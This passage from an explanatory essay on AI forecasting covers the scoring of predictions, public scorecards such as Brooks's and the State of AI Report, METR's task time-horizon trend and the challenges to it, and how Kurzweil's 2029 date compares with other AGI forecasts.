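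### Scoring probabilities and dates

Muehlhauser points out that the meaning of a 50 percent hit rate depends on whether the forecaster was 90 percent or 50 percent confident. The usual way to take confidence into account is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25.

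The table shows the scores for three ways of forecasting the same five events. Ann gives every event a 90 percent probability. Ben varies his probabilities from event to event. The simple rule is to give every event 40 percent, because similar events have happened about 40 percent of the time.

| Event | Happened? | Ann's forecast | Squared error | Ben's forecast | Squared error | Simple rule's squared error |
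|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 2 | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 3 | No | 90% | 0.81 | 40% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 4 | No | 90% | 0.81 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 5 | No | 90% | 0.81 | 30% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | | | 0.49 | | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Ann predicted both of the events that happened, but her score is twice as bad as the simple rule's. Ben's score is less than half the simple rule's. Exaggerating makes a forecaster's expected score worse. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70 percent chance, saying so gives an expected squared error of 0.21, while claiming certainty gives 0.30. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

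Scoring dates takes one more step, because a forecaster who names 2029 usually means that the event is likely around then. The forecaster can instead give the probability that the event will have happened by the end of each year, and the scorer can add up the squared errors for all the years. Suppose the probabilities for 2027 to 2032 are 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100 percent. If the event happens in 2031, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.09, 0.25, 0.49, 0.01 and 0, which add up to 0.85. A forecast of 2029 made with complete certainty would be entirely wrong for the end of 2029 and the end of 2030, so it would score 2, the number of years by which it missed. If the event happened in 2029, the certain forecast would score a perfect 0 and the spread-out one 0.45.

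Scoring can start before the event happens, since each year that passes without it counts against anyone who thought it likely by then. Forecasts can also be compared with a simple baseline. If inventions of a certain kind have arrived at a steady rate, with a chance f in any year, the chance of at least one within T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. At 3 percent a year, that is 60 percent within thirty years. A forecaster who uses a curve should be able to beat this baseline by saying which years are more likely than others. Kurzweil gives single dates without probabilities, so nobody can score him this way without inventing the probabilities for him.

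### Why each link needs its own record

A forecast that people will be using a new capability by a given year depends on four steps: the hardware trend, the threshold, the working product and its adoption. If each step has an 80 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the chance that all four succeed is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. For the forecast to be 80 percent likely, each step would need a chance of almost 95 percent.

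Back-tests of cost curves test only the first step. If they raised confidence in that step from 80 to 95 percent, the chance that every step holds would rise only from 41 to 49 percent. A track record that validates the method should therefore score each step separately. Armstrong and Sotala similarly suggest that people who predict AI break the problem into parts and make interim predictions, because experts rarely become accurate at tasks that give them no feedback.

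### Right but late

Some of Kurzweil's defenders accept the poor marks for 2019 but say he is right about what will happen and only his dates are too early. Whether anyone can test this depends on how long a delay the defenders allow. One version is that everything arrives ten years after his date. Another is that progress is half as fast as he expected, so a prediction made in 1999 takes twice as long to come true.

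| Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for | Come true if he is ten years early | Come true if progress is half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2019 | 2019 |
| 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |
| 2029 | 2039 | 2059 |

The predictions for 2009 cannot be used to distinguish the two versions, since under both they come true in 2019. The first test comes in 2029, when a new panel could grade the predictions for 2019 again. If Kurzweil is ten years early, most of them should be true by then. If progress is half as fast as he expected, the world of 2029 should resemble the one he expected in 2014, and many of them should still be false. By 2039, most of his predictions for 2029 should be true if he is ten years early, but only those for 2019 if progress is half as fast.

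The score for 2019 will probably rise in any case. Most of the predictions describe technologies that stay in use once they arrive, so nearly any such list scores higher as time passes. A defender would have to say now what score counts as "mostly true", perhaps 80 percent, and accept that a rise from 24 to only 45 percent would refute the ten-year version.

Neither a fixed delay nor half-speed progress fits the hardware well. In 2023, price-performance was six years behind the 2001 formula, while half-speed progress would have put it twelve years behind. But the delay is growing, because at the measured rates of improvement price-performance will reach the formula's 2023 figure eight to seventeen years late. The timing of other predictions also varies. A computer beat the world chess champion a year before Kurzweil's deadline, and carbon nanotubes may never replace silicon.

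Both versions also move his best-known date, 2029 for human-level AI, to 2039 or 2059. Anyone who uses them to excuse the results for 2019 can't consistently rely on the 2029 date.

A defender who doesn't say how late the forecasts will be can answer every failure by adding more years. The claim becomes only that these things will happen eventually, which no observation could ever refute. Many people would agree with that without using technology curves. This defence gives up the dates, which were Kurzweil's distinctive contribution.

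### Two public scorecards

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept one of the more disciplined public records of dated forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that each development would happen by a certain year, no earlier than a certain year, or not in his lifetime, which he defines as not before 2050. In his reviews he leaves the original wording unchanged and colours the predictions green when he was right, red when he was too pessimistic and blue when he was too optimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions have held up well but were a little too optimistic overall.

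Brooks also keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that company executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his reading none of those had come true, even late. Brooks had expected much slower progress, so his forecasts on this subject were clearly better than the executives'.

But he scores his own predictions, and some of the scores are debatable. He had predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the start of 2025 he was writing that Waymo, Google's sister company, had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like one. He does not count this as a plain error, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck, but someone else might.

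The "no earlier than" form is also easy to satisfy. Brooks said that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent, so he was right, but "not before 2026" would have been right too. He now says 2027 was probably far too optimistic. For a few events he gave both an earliest and a latest year, which is a stricter test.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks settled seven more predictions ahead of their dates, leaving nineteen open, none due before 2030. One of the seven was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the largest American cities before 2028. Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026, so he is very probably right, but under strict scoring the prediction would stay open until 2028.

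The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of AI research and business, has a larger record over a much shorter horizon. Each edition since 2018 ends with up to ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for those that were partly right. The latest batch did worse, with two hits, five partly right and three misses. The editors say that their misses were more often wrong about timing than direction. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but this didn't happen until about 2022.

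*AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) argues that 50 percent is the wrong benchmark because most of the report's predictions concern unusual events. This is partly true, but the full list also includes correct predictions that something would not change, such as that Nvidia would keep its lead over other chipmakers and that governments would agree on little beyond voluntary AI commitments. Without a rival forecast on the same questions, nobody can tell whether a 48 percent hit rate is good.

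Readers can check the marking against the published reasons, and it is sometimes generous. One prediction was that a small image-recognition model would match the best existing one with a tenth of the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The editors marked it correct, citing a model that had about a fifth as many parameters and was slightly less accurate. One of the nine open predictions is "AGI 2027" (artificial general intelligence), with no test for deciding whether it has come true.

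| Condition | Kurzweil's 1999 book | Brooks | State of AI Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable event and date | Sometimes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Stated probability | No | No | No |
| Agreed list of predictions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent judges | Yes, Armstrong's volunteers | No | No |
| Rival forecast | No | For self-driving cars | No |
| Longest horizon scored so far | 20 years | 8 years | 1 year |

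Both scorecards show that keeping a public list of predictions for years is practical, but neither tests Kurzweil's method, because neither consists mainly of dates read off curves.

### Horizons beyond ten years

Muehlhauser wanted to know how far a grant-making organisation could rely on forecasts at least ten years ahead. He looked for studies that had scored large collections of them and found only a few, including those by Albright, by Fye and colleagues, and by Kott and Perconti. All had serious faults. The old forecasts were often vague and rarely included probabilities, and there was usually no simple method to compare them with. He commissioned a new study from researchers who had worked on one of the earlier ones, but its results were also hard to learn from. By October 2019 he had found no study of a large, varied collection of long-range forecasts that avoided these problems.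 The apparent advantage of information technology in the older studies therefore rests on weaker evidence than their percentages suggest.

The best-known forecasting research mostly covers shorter periods. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, most questions had a horizon of one to six months. But Tetlock had also asked experts for 25-year forecasts in 1988 and 1997, which have since come due. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change.

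The 25-year nuclear forecasts were surprisingly good. Tetlock and colleagues compared randomly chosen pairs of countries, one that acquired nuclear weapons and one that did not. Specialists had given the first country a higher probability 97 percent of the time, and educated non-specialists 89 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that many of the questions were easy, such as whether Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to become a nuclear power. They had also deliberately chosen things that seldom change, and their samples were small. The result shows that some forecasts 25 years ahead can be accurate, but Kurzweil forecasts rapid change in technology, not things that mostly stay the same.

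Forecasters have begun to build longer records. *Forecasting our world in data the next 100 years* describes a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, with 30 questions and horizons of up to a century. Back-tests can shorten the wait for evidence about the trends themselves, but not about capabilities and their adoption. Twenty-year forecasts made in 2026 will come due in 2046, the year after Kurzweil's date for the Singularity.

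## Trend forecasts of AI capability since 2025

Since 2025, forecasters have been able to use a curve from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit research group, that plots the length of the software tasks an AI system can complete against the system's release date. That length has doubled several times since 2024, so a forecast based on the curve can be tested within a year, much sooner than one based on Kurzweil's. The curve also tracks what AI systems can do, whereas Kurzweil's chart tracks the price and speed of their hardware. Forecasters therefore no longer have to estimate how much hardware produces a given ability, but they must still guess what ability on test tasks means for ordinary work.

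### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method. It uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. One of the longest, making a program for testing share trades run thirty times faster, takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or a researcher's estimate if there was no usable time.

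Each AI system then tries each task about eight times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the system's 50 percent time horizon. It measures the difficulty of tasks the system can do, not how long the system works, since AI systems usually finish several times faster than people. The same curve gives the 80 percent horizon, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter.

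The forecast comes from a second fit, a straight line through the logarithm of the horizon h plotted against release date. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, doubling every 207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days. The paper's first version gave about seven months, and the 207-day figure comes from a revision that includes o3. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to 167 hours, a working month, and expected AI systems to reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

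Forecasters trust the slope of the trend line more than the measured time horizon of any one system, meaning the length of the tasks it can complete. If the test's tasks happen to be easy, every system's measured horizon rises together, which moves the line up without making it much steeper.

### What the choice of fit does to a date

In January 2026, METR changed the tasks it uses to measure AI systems' time horizons. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but it fell from 165 to 131 days for systems released since 2023 and from 109 to 89 days for those released since 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper although the systems had not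 changed.

METR corrected a statistical mistake two months later. A penalty term had made the fitted success curves too shallow, and removing it lowered the time horizons of recent systems by up to 20 percent, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The trend since 2023 hardly changed. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, from METR's results file, and about 188 days for the whole period. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) gives the same figure for the trend since 2023.

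The next table shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours at three of these rates. The first column of dates starts from 16 hours, METR's lower bound for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. The second starts from 7 hours 11 minutes, a cautious estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. The last column is for 80 percent success and starts from Opus 4.6's horizon at that level, about 70 minutes.

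| Doubling time | From 16 hours | From 7 hours 11 minutes | At 80 percent success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | February 2027 | March 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | September 2027 | August 2028 |
| 207 days | March 2028 | September 2028 | February 2030 |

Going from a 16-hour horizon to a one-month horizon of 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings, or 10 months at the fastest rate and 23 at the slowest. Halving the starting value delays the date by only one doubling time. Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 delays it by nine months to two years, although both dates are for a "one-month horizon". Quoting such a date without the success rate and the period used to fit the trend leaves out most of what determines it.

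Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview also provide a short test of the three rates. The last system in the January fits was Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. Extending each rate from there gives the following forecasts.

| | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast at 207 days | 6.8 hours | 8.4 hours |
| Forecast at 131 days | 7.8 hours | 10.8 hours |
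| Forecast at 89 days | 9.4 hours | 15.1 hours |
| METR's estimate | 12.0 hours | At least 16 hours |

All three forecasts were too low, even though the starting value predated the March correction and was probably a little too high. But two systems are not enough to establish that the fastest rate is right. METR's margins of error have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and individual systems have always scattered around the trend line.

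The estimates have also become less reliable as AI systems approach the limit of the test. No task takes longer than about 30 hours, and METR has human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) calls the set "nearly saturated". When METR added Mythos Preview to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. A year earlier, the same problem affected estimates at shorter task lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range the leading systems had reached in 2025, and that the topics of those tasks were public.

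The estimate for Opus 4.6 depended heavily on a few tasks. Its horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes without the public ones, mainly because it did very well on a handful of machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. In another check, METR marked every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the system's record had improved. Occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length.

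### An S-curve with its turning point in June 2025

The best-known challenge to METR's exponential trend is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026). The paper fitted a logistic S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading systems and put the turning point, after which growth slows, on 6 June 2025. METR had said that any such point was far in the future.

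The S-curve fitted the existing data well, with a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But the method of comparison favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They chose its parameters to minimise the errors in minutes, so the fit depends almost entirely on the latest systems. METR fitted its line to minimise proportional errors, which gives GPT-2's two seconds as much weight as GPT-5's two hours. Ge and colleagues also tested the curves on the data they had used to fit them.

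The S-curve's ceiling is not stated, but it can be estimated, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here falls in early June 2025. On METR's old tasks, the time horizon was 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August, so it was close to two hours in early June, which implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. Opus 4.5, which is not in the data used for the curve, had already reached 4 hours 49 minutes on those tasks, although the uncertainty was large enough that its true horizon could have been under two hours.

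The later estimates use the new tasks, which raised the figures for recent systems. Repeating the calculation with the new figures for o3 and GPT-5 puts the ceiling at about five and a half hours. Opus 4.6's 12 hours is more than twice that, but the lowest figures METR obtained for it, using only private tasks and correcting for errors in the human times, are just over five hours. A determined defender of the S-curve could therefore have held to it until April. Mythos Preview's estimate of at least 16 hours is about three times the ceiling, a gap that is hard to explain by the change of tasks or the usual margin of error.

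Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which later results have not contradicted. It treats a system's ability as the product of the language model's basic ability and its gain from training to reason step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024. Each part follows its own S-curve. Basic ability passed its turning point in November 2024, and reasoning was expected to pass its own in June 2026. While reasoning was improving quickly, the product of the two could keep growing almost exponentially. This is Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves, except that Ge and colleagues do not assume that a third method will arrive on time.

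For dates up to early July 2026, this model gave almost the same projections as the exponential that METR had fitted to the older data. The high estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are therefore not evidence for one over the other. Testing which is more accurate requires results from after July, but at the start of September METR's tracker still had no system newer than Mythos Preview.

METR saw no slowing from which to estimate a ceiling, so it did not adopt a logistic curve. Jonas Moss made a similar point about the whole dispute in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, posted the same month as the S-curve paper. Ge and colleagues were right that the data allowed for a plateau, but their simplest curve put it far too low.

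### What a doubling measures

A forecaster who extends METR's line treats every doubling as an equal step. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by reanalysing the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take, so a task that takes ten times as long is always harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of that relationship from the data. They also allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and accounted for the tendency of tasks from the same family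 to be similarly difficult.

They found that difficulty rises roughly in a straight line over most of the range, but is nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. A half-hour task is hardly more difficult for AI than a three-minute one. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's chart.

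To test whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, they fitted each model to about four-fifths of the 79 task families and predicted success on the rest. Their two models had better average scores than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era systems, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new horizon estimates for these systems fell outside METR's original margins of error. For the strongest systems, the new and old success curves were almost the same.

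The reanalysis also shows that repeated attempts at a task provide less information than they seem to. Systems succeeded every time or failed every time on 83 percent of tasks, compared with about 60 percent expected if attempts were independent, as METR's basic model assumes. An eighth attempt usually has the same result as the first seven, so testing more varied tasks would help more than repeating the same ones.

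Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Their own measure of ability, once rescaled, nearly matched METR's horizons (R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). The steady rise on METR's chart therefore does not come only from systems crossing the flat stretch, although many of those released in 2023 and 2024 did cross it.

The more serious problem for dated forecasts is that nobody has measured how difficulty changes with task length between 16 and 167 hours. Difficulty may level off again in that range, and AI systems would then reach a one-month horizon sooner than the line indicates, or it may rise steeply, and they would reach it later. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same straight line, so a forecast of the one-month horizon extrapolates both the growth of ability over time and the relationship between difficulty and length.

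### If computing growth slows

The horizon has grown during a period in which AI companies increased their computing power exponentially. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen if that increase slowed. In their model, the horizon, h, depends on the computing used for training, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. Better algorithms come from experiments, which use computing power E:

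h = F(A · C) and dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) · E^λ.

The second equation is Jones's, with experiments in place of researchers. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If C and E both grow at a rate g, then A · C grows at (1 + λ/β)g. Since the horizon h and computing have both grown at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues infer that h is proportional to a power of A · C. The horizon's growth rate is then a fixed multiple of g, so halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

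In one forecast based on OpenAI's projections of its spending, computing grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50 percent success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent success the delay is seven years, because more of the growth has to happen after the slowdown.

The evidence for a power law is moderate. Within two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, larger training runs produced longer horizons at a similar rate, but the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. The forecasting model also assumes that progress in algorithms depends on computing power, not on the supply of researchers. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more hardware, so anyone who expects one would reject the forecast.

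The delay is smaller if algorithms keep improving at the same pace when growth in computing slows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 percent of horizon growth and more computing for the rest. On that estimate, halving the growth of computing would reduce horizon growth by 27 percent. The doubling time would rise from the current 207 days to about 284, compared with 414 under Whitfill and colleagues' model.

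*METR time horizons now 10x/year* gives another reason growth could slow. It attributes some of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Companies could expand this training quickly because it started as a small share of their spending. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once the training makes up a sizable share. The estimates for early 2026 show no such slowing, but they cover only part of that period.

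### Other kinds of task

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks, most of which have rougher data than METR's own tests. In mathematics contests, science questions and programming, horizons ranged from about 50 to more than 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. On tasks that require using a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

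Here too, a lower starting point matters less than a slower rate. A time horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or not quite two years at four months per doubling. A hundredfold improvement takes 6.6 doublings, or a little over two years at that rate but 11 years at Tesla's. METR found exponential or faster growth in every area it examined. This finding supports Kurzweil's general expectation, but it doesn't justify using the software rate to date progress in robotics or driving.

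For some tasks, human time is the wrong measure of difficulty for AI systems. A video's length barely predicts how hard it is for an AI system to answer questions about it. On a test of real freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier than real work in the same field, because developers can train their systems on anything a computer can mark easily.

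### From test tasks to real work

Kwa and colleagues examined whether the trend would hold for more realistic work. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether conditions change during the task or whether a mistake uses up something irreplaceable. AI systems did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. This suggests that messiness delays a capability by a fixed number of doublings, at least over the range they tested.

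METR also gave AI systems a few problems from its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve them as the code's maintainers, and the systems succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict. So a task that METR would count as ten hours might take a maintainer between 33 minutes and two hours. At 131 days per doubling, that difference equals 10 to 18 months of progress. Employers with experienced staff will therefore benefit later than METR's chart suggests, though this delay may not apply to those who would otherwise hire a newcomer.

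The need for reliability causes a further delay. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the creators of the measure, warns that people cannot necessarily delegate every task shorter than a model's time horizon. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more. METR cannot measure a 99 percent horizon, because that would take about 300 varied and almost error-free tasks at each length. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls METR's existing tasks contrived and objects that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample of people.

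In *Where is my ten minute AGI?*, Epoch AI asked why systems with time horizons of an hour had not automated most ten-minute jobs. Part of the answer is that horizons differ so much between tasks. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, people succeeded 73 percent of the time and typically needed less than two minutes. The best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40 percent.

Evidence from workplaces is mixed. In a randomised trial in early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers working on projects they knew well. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the result is a poor guide to 2026, but it shows that a system can have a long time horizon without saving its user any time. More recently, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programming activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent. People still have to decide what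 to build, check it, connect it to other systems and maintain it.

If AI lets organisations write their own programs, they should eventually buy fewer, so Malo and colleagues looked for changes in software purchases. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because coding agents could build what it needed. The survey does not show how much money was involved or whether the home-made programs worked. Purchased software's share of American investment still grew, as did installations of the commercial programs that Malo and colleagues tracked.

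The time horizon trend corresponds to real gains in programming, but nobody has found a stable rate for converting one into the other. Doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over. One reason, according to METR, is that even if a system needs help half as often, its remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

### Forecasts that were too fast and too slow

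Some forecasts from this period can already be checked. The most detailed is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of that year. When Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded its predictions for 2025, they found that progress on the measurable ones was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative ones were on schedule. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 65 percent on the OSWorld benchmark for mid-2025, but Epoch AI reported about 40 percent that year.

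If the whole scenario ran at 65 percent of the expected pace, the 23 months before the superhuman programmer would become 35, and the date would move to about March 2028. That would be a small error compared with those in Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. But the authors graded their own predictions, and the first year was the least unusual part of the scenario. The later dates depend on AI speeding up AI research, and a year of benchmark scores is little evidence of whether that will happen.

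Their forecasting model is also very sensitive to its assumptions. METR notes that changing one setting, which controls how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes, can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. There is little data to estimate this setting. It plays the same role as the exponent r in the knowledge equation discussed earlier, where tiny changes moved a date by decades.

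Most experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and in 2026 the institute found signs that its current expert panel was still too cautious about benchmarks.

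These results support forecasting from trends rather than from general caution, at least for benchmark scores over a few years. They do not show that experts are too cautious about jobs or economic effects. Those depend on how people use the systems, so an expert who underestimated every test score could still be right about when companies will replace their staff.

### Where the 2029 date stands

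Kurzweil's date for human-level AI once looked extreme. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2060 for machines that can do every task better than people. A year later the median was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, compares this survey with other kinds of forecast.

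| Source of forecast | Central date or range | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2029 | Human-level AI, under several definitions |
| Some credible forecasters, including heads of AI laboratories | Within one to four years of early 2026 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing | The 2030s | AGI |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | 2047 | Machines outperform people at every task |
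| The same survey | 2116 | Full automation of human labour |

Kurzweil's forecast for AGI is still earlier than the central estimates, but no longer much earlier, and some well-informed people expect AGI even sooner. The researchers' survey predates the reasoning systems and most of METR's long-horizon results, so a new survey might well give earlier dates.

Kurzweil kept his date for decades while others moved towards it, which is evidence in his favour, but weaker evidence than the outcome itself would be. Sarma and colleagues consider agreement between different methods a stronger signal than any single forecast, but many forecasters now look at the same computing trends and the same METR chart, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. Sarma and colleagues also find that the field has too few forecasts with known results to judge how accurate any of these methods are.

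The definitions in the table matter as much as the dates. The two questions in the 2023 survey sound similar, but their answers are 69 years apart. Kurzweil's definitions of the 2029 milestone also differ, and none requires employers to have adopted the system. If METR's horizon keeps growing at the rates measured so far, AI systems could complete month-long software tasks half the time before the end of 2029, but METR's tests involve no collaboration with other people, which most month-long projects require.
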